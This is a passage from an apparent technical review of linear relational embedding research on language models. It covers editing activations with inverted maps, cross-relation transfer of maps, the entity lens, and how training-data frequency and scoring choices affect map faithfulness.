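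2. For every training prompt whose answer is France, they calculate W†(o − b), using a rank of 192.
3. They average the results and scale the average to length one. Since this removes any overall scaling, they leave out β.

To classify a city, they take the dot product of its activation with each country's direction and choose the country with the largest. To edit it, they subtract the old direction and add the new one:

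h′ = h + γ‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and γ is 0.075 for Llama2-7b and 0.05 for GPT-J. They make this edit at the subject's last token in every layer so that attention cannot read the unedited activation from an earlier layer.

Chanin and colleagues trained on half of the facts and tested on the other half, with at least one training example for every object, so only the subjects were new at test time. They therefore had to exclude one-to-one relations such as country to capital, in which no two subjects share an object. Those relations gave the most convincing evidence of transfer for Hernandez and colleagues' maps.

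The table compares the LRC with a version built from the final layer and the object's first token, as in the original LRE, and with a support vector machine.

| Method | Llama2-7b: accuracy | Llama2-7b: successful edits | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| LRC, final layer and first token | 74% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| Support vector machine | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |

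LRCs were better than the support vector machine classifier for both reading and editing in Llama2-7b. In GPT-J, their advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the classifier did slightly better in two of the five random splits. LRCs' advantage in edits was significant in every split for both models. Moving the object layer from the end of the model to layer 21 and using all the object's tokens raised accuracy in Llama2-7b by seven points but did not improve the edits, another case where a better direction for reading was no better for control.

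Chanin and colleagues use an easier test for their edits than Hernandez and colleagues do. They count an edit as successful whenever the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third is more probable than both. For example, an edit meant to change Hamburg's country from Germany to France would pass if the model then gave Germany 5%, France 10% and Poland 60%. The 84% for GPT-J therefore can't be compared with the original causality score of 81%. The relations also differ, and Chanin and colleagues edit at every layer.

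Chanin and colleagues fitted the LRE on a single example and varied whether it had the same object as the LRC. Accuracy and edit success were both 31% when the example for "located in France" was a French city, but rose to 69% and 70% when it was a city in another country. Chanin and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suspect that examples with different objects have a regularising effect that discourages the direction from fitting details of one example.

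The algebra suggests a more specific reason. If the map's only example is a French city with activation s₀ and late activation o, then b = o − Ws₀, and W†(o − b) equals W†Ws₀, the projection of s₀ onto the strongest input directions of W. This projection includes whatever the city shares with cities everywhere. If the example's object is a different country, with late activation o₁, the result also contains W†(o − o₁), which represents the difference between the two countries.

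### Newer models and stricter checks

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) applied the LRC method to category memberships such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" and "a dolphin is a cetacean". They tested four Llama and Qwen models on branches of each hierarchy that they had not used to fit the maps. In Llama 3.1 8B, LRC had an accuracy of 0.75 and its edits succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.55 and 35% for a support vector machine. The support vector machine had the advantage of training on some of the test data.

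They also replaced each edit with a random direction of the same length. The success rate fell from 56% to 0.14%, so the size of the edit alone cannot explain its effect. But a direction that was good for reading was sometimes almost useless for editing. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, accuracy was 0.76 but only 12% of edits succeeded, slightly fewer than with directions made by averaging activations.

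The looser criterion again overstates how well the edits work. For a set of edits between neighbouring categories, such as Japan to China, Sakata and colleagues ranked all the answer choices. The new category came first in 31 to 38% of cases, depending on the model, up from about 1% without the edit. When an edit failed in Llama 3.1 8B, the top choice stayed the same in 86% of cases. Most failures therefore seem to come from edits that are too weak, and few from edits that push the model to another answer.

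In an experiment that varied which layers were edited in Llama 3.1 8B, edits at layers 12 to 21 succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 40% for layers 1 to 10, even though the map runs from layer 12 to layer 21. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the information has already moved elsewhere by the later layers. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that, in the same model, the subject's activations were usually sufficient for the right answer by about layer 5. The edits show that the directions influence the answer, but they are weak evidence that the model uses them at the layers where the researchers fitted the map.

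### Using the map to test another direction

The inverted map is closely related to a replacement test. If the LRE is exact for both subjects, then o′ − o = βW(s′ − s), and the edit becomes

W†(o′ − o) = βW†W(s′ − s) = βP(s′ − s),

where P is the projection onto the k strongest input directions of W. With β = 1, this is exactly the replacement formula for that subspace. With β = 2.25, the edit moves the activation in the same direction but 2.25 times as far. For cities and countries in GPT-J, the test is therefore roughly an exaggerated swap in a 115-dimensional subspace.

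An LRE can also test a direction found by other means, such as a difference of averages. The following predictions are a derivation from the LRE's formula, not an experimental result. Adding a vector d to the subject should change the map's output by

LRE(s + d) − LRE(s) = βWd.

Removing the component along a unit vector u should change it by

LRE(s − uuᵀs) − LRE(s) = −βWuuᵀs.

Researchers can compare each prediction with the change in the model's late activation after the same edit. They should edit only the layer where they fitted the map, because W does not describe the effect of editing several layers at once.

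*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) combines the two approaches. It averages Jacobians over a thousand general prompts and multiplies the result by the output matrix, which gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. It then swaps an activation's coordinates along two of these directions and leaves the part perpendicular to both unchanged. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe the averaged Jacobian as a first-order causal transfer operator, meaning it estimates how a small change to an activation affects later outputs.

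For a small example, suppose the output consists of just two numbers, the scores for France and Germany, and that

βW = [3, 1; −2, 1], b = (0, 5),

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. Hamburg's activation is (0.2, 0.4), so the map gives scores of 1 and 5. The candidate direction for "located in France" is u = (0.6, 0.8). Adding 2u should change the scores by βW(2u) = (5.2, −0.8), to 6.2 and 4.2. If the model's actual scores after the edit are 5.8 and 4.5, the map and the intervention agree. The direction changes the answer, and by about as much as the map fitted on other cities predicts.

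The removal test uses the same numbers. Bordeaux's activation is (2, 1), which gives scores of 7 and 2, and its dot product with u is 2. Removing the component along u should change the scores by (−5.2, 0.8), to 1.8 and 2.8, which would put Germany narrowly ahead.

Agreement between the predicted and actual changes in output is informative only if the edit is about as large as the natural differences between subjects and the subjects are new. For very small edits at the fitting subjects, agreement follows from the construction of W, which is the average of the model's slopes there. Multiplying by β would make the prediction too large. Agreement also can't rule out every dormant pathway. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the output is a linear function with weights (0, 2, 1), so its Jacobian is the same everywhere. Swapping the disputed direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the activation, and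 the predicted and actual changes in output are both 4.

A second candidate direction is (0, 1). If three times this vector is added to Hamburg, the map predicts that both scores will rise by 3, to 4 and 8, so the answer should still be Germany. Suppose the model's actual scores are 9 and 6, and it answers "France". The direction controls the answer, but through a response that the map does not contain. One possible cause is a unit that is switched off at all the fitting subjects, like those Liu and Chen planted in the later layers. Its slope is zero there, so it contributes nothing to W, but a large edit can still turn it on. Alternatively, the map may be inaccurate for Hamburg. Researchers can check this by comparing the map's output with the model's before the edit, then repeating the edit in smaller steps to see where the two diverge.

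The map can also predict "France" while the model still answers "Germany". If the map was trained by regression, this is most likely because it relies on information that correlates with location but that the later layers ignore. A map built from Jacobians can make the same error if the slopes at the subjects used to fit it do not hold for Hamburg. Before concluding that the model does not use the direction, researchers should replace Hamburg's whole activation with that of a French city at the same layer. If the model still doesn't answer "France", the edit was probably made at too late a layer for any direction to work.

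## When a map also works on other relations, phrasings and domains

A map fitted for one relation sometimes gives correct answers for another. Suppose a map fitted on cities and their countries also gives "Italy" for pizza. A dish has no location, so the map must have captured something other than "is located in", perhaps whichever country the model associates with a subject. The two relations would then share directions in activation space. But the map could also succeed because it tends to output a few answers that are common in both relations. If each relation needs its own map, the relations may still have a similar structure in separate subspaces.

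### Applying every map to every relation

Christ and colleagues fitted a map for each relation in a collection, applied it to the subjects of every other relation, and recorded how often it gave the right object. They call this cross-evaluation. In the table of scores, the entry in row j and column l is the score of relation j's map on relation l's subjects, so the diagonal holds each map's score on its own relation.

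Christ and colleagues trained and scored their maps against the first token of the true object, whereas faithfulness originally meant agreement with the model's own answer. The table therefore shows what linear maps can extract from the activations, whether or not the model uses that information.

They began with the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues had used, in GPT-J. Most maps did best on their own relation and poorly on the others, but several scored above 0.7 on a relation they were not fitted on. They then assembled 79 relations, many of which they chose because they seemed to share a property. Groups of relations now exchanged maps, and these groups appear as blocks in the table:

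| Block | Relations in it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Characteristic, university degree or occupation to gender | About 0.65 in every combination |
| Fruit colour | Fruit to inside colour, fruit to outside colour | About 0.3, on their own relation and on each other's |
| Country | Landmark to country, language to country and others | High scores within the block |
| Antonym | Adjective to antonym, noun to antonym | High scores within the block |
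| Copying | Chip to manufacturer, theorem to mathematician | Maps succeed by repeating the start of the subject's name |

Scores between blocks with no common property were zero. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed a similar block structure.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and do not represent specific relations. The copying block is an exception, since its relations share only the fact that the name contains the answer. For the Intel Core i7 chip, a map only has to repeat "Intel".

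Christ and colleagues came to this question after finding that a small shared model with under a million parameters could generate maps for all 47 relations, whose full matrices have about 788 million in total. Properties shared between the relations would help explain this compression, but the 47 relations overlap little in meaning. The researchers infer that the maps also share some structure unrelated to meaning, so the compression is weak evidence for the property reading.

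### Favourite answers

In the gender block, a score of 0.65 may be little or no better than a constant answer, because there are only two possible answers and always giving the more common one is right at least half the time. Three maps that all tended to output the same gender could have produced these scores. The three relations have only 30, 38 and 19 subjects, so each score has a standard error of 8 to 11 percentage points. Christ and colleagues report the score of a constant answer in other experiments, but not for cross-evaluation.

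Some evidence counts against this explanation. Christ and colleagues expected the map for each gender relation to work on all the others, but the relations about named people (authors, athletes, actors and so on) formed a separate block, although the possible answers were the same. Sharing a set of answers was therefore not enough for the maps to transfer. Either the maps extract gender differently from names and from occupations, or the two groups of maps are biased towards different answers. Comparing every entry in the table with the score from always giving the same answer would help to decide between these.

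Giving the same answer for every input can't explain much of the country block. The dataset has 27 cities in 21 countries, so a constant answer would be right for at most seven cities. To do better, a map fitted on landmarks or languages has to distinguish one city from another. The block also includes a relation from first names to countries. First names have no location, so a map that works for both names and cities has probably captured a general association with a country. This is good evidence for the property reading.

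The maps may still be able to represent something more specific, though. Most cities are strongly associated with only one country, so "the country a city is in" and "the country it brings to mind" give the same answer.

### Same subjects, different answers

A better test uses two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer, but different correct answers. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney. If the maps for both relations give "Sydney", they have captured only a city associated with Australia. If each map gives the correct answer for its relation, the maps must distinguish the relations in some way.

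Ordinary data can hide the difference between mapping a country to its capital and mapping it to its largest city. The two relations share 18 countries in the standard dataset, and for nine of them the capital is also the largest city. A perfect map for capitals would therefore score 50% on largest cities for these countries without representing city size.

Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The largest-city map gave the right answer for 12 of them. The capital map gave the capital for 12, so it could have given the largest city for at most the other ten. The complete maps are therefore at least partly specific to their relations.

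The capital map still worked with the other map's matrix, which suggested that the offset determines the kind of city. Rohweder and colleagues also made the reverse swap and tried a matrix from a prompt about each country's currency:

| Matrix combined with the relation's own offset | Capitals right, out of 22 | Largest cities right, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 12 | 12 |
| From the other city relation | 12 | 8 |
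| From the currency prompt | 6 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The matrices are partly interchangeable, but a matrix from a more distant relation recovers only about half as many answers. The property reading therefore fits the matrix better than the complete map. The matrix provides information about cities associated with the country, and the offset helps to select one. Some errors, such as Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for Morocco, also fit this explanation. With only 22 countries, the drop from 12 to 8 could partly be chance.

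The father and mother relations would provide a stronger test, because the answers to both are people and the two relations share 748 subjects in the dataset. But the maps for these relations match the model only 7% of the time, so swapping them would show little.

Ravfogel and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training a small one-layer transformer on invented facts. The facts covered 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, and each relation paired every subject with a random member of the same pool of 4,096 answers. No answer was more common than another, and a subject's answer for one relation gave no clue to its answer for any other. When the model's vectors had enough dimensions, a separate linear map for each relation gave the correct answer for nearly all subjects left out of the fitting.

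They then inverted each map and used it to change one fact about a subject. The model usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its answers for the others. A map that captured only a favourite answer or a broad property could not produce this result, so a network can represent each relation in its own linear form when its training data require it. Real facts are more correlated than the ones used here, so a pretrained language model may have less need to separate them.

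Models with too few dimensions make errors similar to those the property reading predicts. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with about 0.4% expected by chance.

### Maps for relations left out of training

The compressed model that Christ and colleagues trained takes a vector representing a relation and produces that relation's map, so it can produce maps for relations it was never trained on. They held out 20 of the 79 relations for testing and trained it on the rest. Its maps beat always giving the same answer on 15 of the 20 and beat maps fitted individually with Jacobians on 12.

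The approach worked only for relations so close to one in the training set that their maps were effectively interchangeable. For example, a model that had learned a map from landmarks to countries could reuse it for cities. This supports the claim that close relations share directions, but it gives no reason to expect a good map for an unfamiliar relation.

The results for arithmetic were very different. Christ and colleagues used 50 relations, such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", and again left a quarter out of training. Across three runs, the generated maps averaged 0.96 on the unseen relations and 0.992 on the training relations.

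Shared answers can't explain this, because the number 20 is a subject in both "plus 6" and "plus 7", but the right answers are 26 and 27. To get both right, the model has to use the vector for the relation. When Christ and colleagues replaced these vectors with random ones, the model could still memorise its training examples but did much worse on new pairs of subject and object.

Paccanaro and Hinton's circle of digits shows how such maps could be predictable. On the circle, "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees and "+5" is a rotation by 180 degrees. The average of the two matrices rotates a vector by 144 degrees and shrinks it by about a fifth. This turns the vector for 4 to the direction of 8, so the average performs "+4". The maps in GPT-J need not be rotations, but a similar regularity would let the compressed model fill in missing relations.

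The test mostly required interpolation. The 50 relations included every addition from 0 to 19 and every subtraction from 1 to 20, so most of the relations left out at random would have had close neighbours in training. The result is good evidence of a shared structure within this range, but weaker evidence that the model would generate the right map for a much larger number.

### Word forms and languages

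*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* tests whether the original method extends to many more relations between words. Its dataset has 40 relations with 50 pairs each, covering word forms, meanings and general knowledge. The researchers fitted each map from eight examples and compared the complete map with its matrix alone, without the offset.

The offset matters much less for relations between word forms, such as singular to plural, than for other relations. In GPT-J, the matrix alone matched the model's answer 90% of the time on 14 word-form relations, and adding the offset raised this to 95%. On the other relations, adding the offset raised the match rate from 40% to 61%.

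One possible reason is copying. The word "righteousness" begins with "righteous", so a map that repeats the subject can be right on the first token. The researchers checked this by counting which top predictions of the matrix were full forms and which were only stems:

| Relation | Correct form | Stem only | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb to noun in "-tion" | 23 | 11 | 9 |
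| Adjective to noun in "-ness" | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The plural map does more than copy its input, and it gets irregular forms such as "children" and "women" right. It also can't be succeeding by repeating one answer, since the 50 plurals begin with 47 different tokens. For nouns in "-ness", however, most of the predictions are just the stem. The 50 answers formed with "un-" have only seven different first tokens, so a map can do well on them by always producing the prefix.

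The contrast between the two kinds of relation also appeared when the researchers tested Llama-7b in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone averaged 56% and the complete map 68%. For the colours of things, the matrix alone averaged 19% and the complete map 70%, while adding just the offset to the subject's activation scored 45%.

The same kind of map works for many relations and languages, which suggests that they have a similar structure. The results don't show that the relations share a direction, because the researchers did not apply a map fitted on one relation or language to another. Applying the matrix for English plurals to German nouns would test this directly.

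### Parent categories in different domains

Sakata and colleagues studied maps from members to parent categories for locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They fitted a matrix on one domain, such as people, and tested it on another, such as organisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed relatively high for many pairs of domains, but edits succeeded much less often than within a domain, and for some pairs they almost never worked.

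The accuracy does not show that the domains share directions. The direction for "mammal" comes from multiplying the activation for "mammal" by the inverse of the borrowed matrix. A matrix that roughly translates middle-layer activations into later ones might work for many nouns, even if it contained nothing specific to categories. A matrix fitted on an unrelated relation, such as the one from the currency prompt, would be a useful control.

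Sakata and colleagues also compared one matrix for all domains with more specialised ones. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the share of successful edits.

| Model | One matrix for everything | One per domain | One per domain and level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 / 53% | 0.82 / 55% | 0.84 / 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 / 36% | 0.72 / 51% | 0.75 / 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.75 / 48% | 0.81 / 50% | 0.81 / 47% |
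| Qwen3 14B | 0.68 / 31% | 0.71 / 35% | 0.74 / 35% |

They conclude that the directions useful for editing are largely specific to a domain. This fits the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where the single matrix lowered edit success by 20 points relative to the most specialised matrices. In the other models, the difference was at most four points, and in Qwen3 8B the single matrix was slightly better. The single matrix was also at a disadvantage, because its training examples included facts that the model might not know. However, it was fitted on examples from all five domains, so its success is consistent with the failure of matrices to transfer from one domain to another.

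To test whether categories have a similar arrangement in each domain, Sakata and colleagues treated each domain's category directions as a cloud of points. They imagined a ball growing around each point and recorded the sizes at which the balls joined into clusters or formed loops. This method, called persistent homology, can compare clouds without matching their points one to one. The average distance between the records was 1.88 for pairs of hierarchies and 4.87 for a hierarchy paired with a control, such as a set of nouns from film reviews.

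This supports a similar structure in separate subspaces, but the controls are not quite comparable. The noun activations came straight from the model, while the category directions were passed through an inverted map, averaged and rescaled to length one. Some of the similarity between hierarchies may come from this processing.

The best evidence of a shared direction comes from another experiment, in which Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent and then tested higher categories. For example, after they changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia as its region, and Africa above Asia as its continent. When all three levels should have changed, the new answer ranked above the old one in 30% of cases for the country, 56% for the region and 63% for the continent. When the new country was in the same region as the old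 one, the answers for region and continent were right 85% of the time.

One edit therefore affects the answers to several questions in a mostly consistent way. The continent changes more often than the country, so its change can't always depend on the country changing first. More likely, the direction for Morocco also carries information about Africa, as the property reading would predict.

### Asking the same question in other words

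Valer and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question affects how linear its answers are. For each allowed answer y, they trained a weight vector w_y and a constant b_y, which give the answer the score w_y · h + b_y. Here h is the activation for a sentence without the question. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities q, and training brings these as close as possible to the probabilities p that the model gives when asked the question. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

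Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

The researchers varied the answer words for the question of whether a statement is true, and translated the question of which language a sentence is in. The table gives results for held-out sentences at a middle layer. The match is an F1 score for predicting the model's top answer, where 1 is perfect.

| Question | Llama-3.1-8B: match | Llama-3.1-8B: divergence | Gemma-2-2B: match | Gemma-2-2B: divergence |
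|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, True or False | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Truth, Valid or Invalid | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Truth, Yes or No | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Language, asked in English | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 2.19 |
| Language, asked in Italian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 2.15 |
| Language, asked in Spanish | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 2.28 |
| Language, asked in Chinese | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 2.17 |

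In Llama, the answers are almost equally easy to predict whatever the wording. Gemma's answers about truth are fairly stable at this layer but vary more in earlier ones. Its answers about language are hard to predict, whichever language the question is in.

Valer and colleagues trained a new probe for each wording, so this isn't a case of one map transferring across wordings. The activation h was the same under every wording because it came from the sentence alone. If a model gives equivalent answers to two versions of a question, a probe that predicts its top answer to one can predict its top answer to the other after a change of labels. Similar scores are therefore expected, and they don't show whether the separately trained probes found the same direction.

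Transfer between phrasings would be easy to test for a question with two answers. The probability of "True" depends on the activation only through its dot product with w_True − w_False, so the probe has one direction. Researchers could fit it on the model's True-or-False answers and apply it unchanged to the Yes-or-No answers. They should report results separately for statements where the two answers conflict, since the same direction and cutoff can't match both.

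## Why the map fails on new subjects for some relations

The gap between the best and worst relations is almost as large in OLMo-3-7B as in GPT-J. Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father.

The tests in GPT-J used only the roughly 200 people whose father the model named correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain the low score for fathers. The score could mean that a person's activation does not encode the father linearly, which would count against any candidate direction for that relation. But it could also come from the choice of layer, the scoring or the way researchers fitted the map.

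### Large answer sets and non-linear decoding

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that for most relations with the worst maps, the answers are names of people or companies. They suggest that there may be too many such names for a model to encode linearly at one layer. The relation between companies and their chief executives fits this idea, since its map had low faithfulness at every layer and for every random choice of fitting examples.

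A network can recall facts without encoding them linearly in the subject. In a study of invented facts, Ravfogel and colleagues trained some one-layer transformers with the subjects' vectors frozen at random values, so these vectors could not encode any answers. Networks with 512 dimensions still learned all the facts for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Linear maps from the subject vectors predicted the answers no better than chance, so the networks must have stored the facts in their other weights.

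However, the size of the answer set is not enough to explain a failure. When training could change the subject vectors, linear maps worked on new subjects even with 4,096 possible answers. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can store R relations with N possible answers each if its vectors have

6R log₂N + 1

dimensions. In their construction, each subject vector has one block of numbers per relation, and the block holds a code for the answer. A relation needs about 60 dimensions for a thousand answers and about 120 for a million. In experiments with eight relations and 128 to 32,768 subjects, the smallest number of dimensions that worked also grew with the logarithm of N.

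A thousand fathers should therefore fit easily into an activation with 4,096 dimensions, although a real model has to store many more relations than these small networks did. The results for OLMo-3-7B also suggest that the map can work when almost every subject has a different answer, as with superheroes and their real identities, where faithfulness was 50%.

If the model decodes fathers non-linearly, the subject's activation may contain no useful direction for "child of this person", even though the model can name the father correctly. A low LRE score is only weak evidence of non-linear decoding, because the method can fail for other reasons.

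### Reading the subject at the wrong layer

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that faithfulness for athletes and their sports falls abruptly after layer 17 of GPT-J because the activation holds information about the athlete in earlier layers but mainly serves to predict the next token in later ones. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the token after the name is "plays", and information about football doesn't help predict it.

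To test this, they removed the relation's wording and gave the model a plain list such as "LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi". Faithfulness then kept rising in the later layers instead of falling.

This result fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Without the relation's wording, the model predicts the sport from the last token of the name, which is also where researchers read the subject's activation s. At the final layer, s and the output activation o are therefore the same vector, and the closer to that layer researchers read s, the less the map has to change it to produce o. Faithfulness should therefore rise in later layers whether or not activations switch roles in ordinary sentences.

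The method itself could also cause the fall. By layer 17, attention may already have copied the sport to the end of the prompt. Changing the athlete's activation would then have little effect on the answer, so the Jacobian would be small even if the activation still encoded the sport. Linear maps trained directly on the answers do not depend on the Jacobian. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in three other models, such maps worked best about 75% of the way through the network and only slightly worse at the final layer.

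Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on ordinary sentences, and their results give some support to the idea of a switch. Linear maps produced the right answer for 71% of new subjects when applied to the vectors before the network's only layer, and for 52% when applied to the vectors after it. Their explanation, much like that of Hernandez and colleagues, is that training rewards the network at the subject's position for predicting the next word of the sentence, which usually isn't the answer.

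A failure at a late layer is therefore not evidence against a direction at an earlier one. But the choice of layer can't explain the results for fathers or chief executives, because Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers for each relation and kept the best, and both scores were still below 10%.

### Answers that are not prominent in the subject's activation

Rohweder and colleagues propose that a map works when the subject's activation already makes the answer prominent, before the model has processed any question. To measure this, they developed the entity lens, which reads out what the model is ready to write about a subject. Like an LRE, it averages Jacobians over several reference subjects, but it uses the same neutral prompt, "[subject] is known for", for every relation.

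The reference subjects are of the same type as the subject being tested, such as other countries for a country. Let s be the subject's activation, and let sᵢ and Jᵢ be the activation and Jacobian for the i-th reference subject. The contrastive version of the lens is the average over the reference subjects of

Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

Subtracting sᵢ from s removes what the subjects have in common. With Spain and Italy as references, the result for Russia should favour "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe". A non-contrastive version omits the subtraction and averages the products Jᵢs.

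The subtraction can also remove the answer when the reference people share it. Rohweder and colleagues applied the lens to 61 French speakers. The contrastive version typically ranked "French" 47th among all tokens when the eight reference people spoke other languages, but 665th when all eight spoke French. Without the subtraction, the ranks were 64th and 55th, respectively.

To score a relation, they find where the lens ranks the model's own answer for each subject and calculate

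−median log₁₀(rank).

A score of −1 means the answer typically ranks 10th, and −4 means 10,000th. The lens uses neither the relation's wording nor its list of answers, and it reads the subject at layer 17 for every relation.

Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the contrastive lens score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The table shows some of the scores converted back into ranks.

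| Relation | Subjects per answer | Typical rank of the answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 1.3 | 3 | 89% |
| Country to capital | 1.0 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Athlete to sport | 63.6 | 17 | 95% |
| Landmark to continent | 189.4 | 270 | 92% |
| Person to father | 1.0 | 5,100 | 7.5% |
| Company to headquarters | 4.1 | 17,000 | 54% |
| Person to university | 1.3 | 24,000 | 59% |
| Company to chief executive | 1.0 | 32,000 | 5% |

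The correlation does not seem to come from relations with easy answers. Adjusting for either the number of subjects per answer or how common the answer tokens are in general gave a correlation of 0.76, and adjusting for both gave 0.78. Leaving out one type of subject at a time, such as all people or all countries, gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80.

The lens score predicts faithfulness less well at the extremes. Faithfulness was 24 to 29 percentage points higher than predicted for the gender of first names, people's universities and the continents of landmarks. In these relations, a few first tokens cover many of the answers, so a map can often be right while using little information about the particular subject.

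For the father, mother and chief executive relations, which have hundreds of possible answers, faithfulness was 26 to 38 percentage points lower than the lens score predicts. For fathers, the predicted faithfulness is about 45%, but the measured value was 7.5%. Low prominence may therefore contribute to this failure, but most of the shortfall needs another explanation.

Rohweder and colleagues compared the lens with ordinary output by letting the model write freely about each subject and counting how often the right answer appeared. The text included the country for 96% of cities but the father for only 11% of people. Across 14 relations, these rates correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the right answer in its top five. But the text included the capital for just 29% of countries, so a map can work well even for facts that the model rarely writes unprompted.

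They also tested whether the lens extracts the same information as a relation's map. They kept each map's offset and replaced the part that depends on the subject with the output of the non-contrastive lens. For 24 athletes, this gave the right sport 21 times, compared with 22 for the complete map and 6 for the offset alone. For 22 countries, it gave the right capital only 7 times, compared with 12 for the complete map. The neutral prompt therefore captures most of the information the map uses for sports, but much less of it for capitals.

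The correlation was weaker in the six other models Rohweder and colleagues tested, ranging from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, decoding the subject's activation predicted faithfulness better than either version of the lens. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation was only 0.34 with the original prompt, and adding a line break before the subject raised it to 0.66. They had a technical reason for the line break, since activations at the first position were unusually large, but they looked for a better prompt only after seeing the low correlation.

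If this explanation is right, a failed map is evidence about how the model represents these subjects, not about the relation in general. The answer might be only weakly present at the layer where researchers read the activation, and the model might add it later, after processing the question. A direction for the answer would then be hard to find at that layer but could exist elsewhere.

### Facts that are rare in the training data

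A map may also fail because the subject and object rarely appeared together in the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* examines this for 24 factual relations in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J. The researchers counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data. For the two OLMo models, they also fitted maps at eight points during training.

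The causality score, the main measure, had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together. It correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and of the object alone (0.59).

Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects had appeared together often enough in training. The threshold, averaged over each relation, was about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Relations that passed it early in training already had high causality, so the number of times subjects and objects appear together seems to matter more than the stage of training. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps.

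For example, the relation between stars and their constellations is rare, with the pairs appearing together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B learned most of the constellations but did not form a good linear map for them.

The LRE scores also contain information about frequency that the language model's accuracy does not. The researchers trained a second model to estimate how often an object appeared in the language model's training data. When this second model used LRE scores, its estimates for relations left out of its training were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more often than estimates based on the language model's probabilities and accuracy. But the estimates could depend heavily on the subject. For Princess Diana, who appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when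 it was Prince Harry.

Frequency seems to predict faithfulness less well than causality. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between faithfulness and the number of documents that mention both subject and object. The frequency of the object alone correlated more strongly, at 0.57, but neither matched the entity lens. They also found that the map for capitals was right for seven of nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of 13 additional countries that are rarer in text. With so few countries, this difference could be chance.

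These results do not show that frequency causes linearity. Testing that would require training models on altered text, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as having fewer possible answers. If frequency is the cause, the map's failure on the father relation would not mean that it is unsuited to a linear representation. A model trained on more text about the same families might have a good map. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing often-mentioned and rarely mentioned pairs within the father relation, which would keep the type of answer the same.

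### First tokens and shared names

Some differences between relations come from the scoring. Always answering "University" would match OLMo-3-7B's answers as often as the map for universities does, so the map's 59% faithfulness is not evidence that the activations encode where people studied.

Rohweder and colleagues found that 61% of mothers' names and 58% of fathers' names share a first token with another, compared with 45% of universities' names. The map for fathers would therefore probably score even lower on full names.

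Scoring errors can also distort comparisons between relations. Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42 between the entity lens and faithfulness before they corrected the scores for two of the 28 relations, presidents' birth years and election years. The scoring had counted a predicted space as a right answer for both relations, which hid much of the correlation.

Names that can refer to more than one thing cause another problem. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the lens ranks "whistlebl" first for him, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens include "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star rho01 Cnc, the lens produces "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also an abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools.

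In these cases, the last few tokens of the name seem to determine which person or thing the activation represents. This could lower the map's faithfulness if the model's later layers use the question to identify the right one, because the map's only input is the activation. Rohweder and colleagues did not measure how many of the maps' errors arise this way.

They think this confusion helps explain why the lens poorly predicts results for individual subjects. Within each relation, they compared the rank of the model's answer under the lens with its rank under the LRE. The median correlation was only 0.24, and it was about −0.4 for universities and occupations.

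When a shared name causes an error, the model has failed to identify the subject, so the error is not evidence against a linear representation of the relation. Researchers could first ask the model to describe each person, then report results separately for those it misidentifies. Scoring the complete answer would avoid the problem of relying on its first token.

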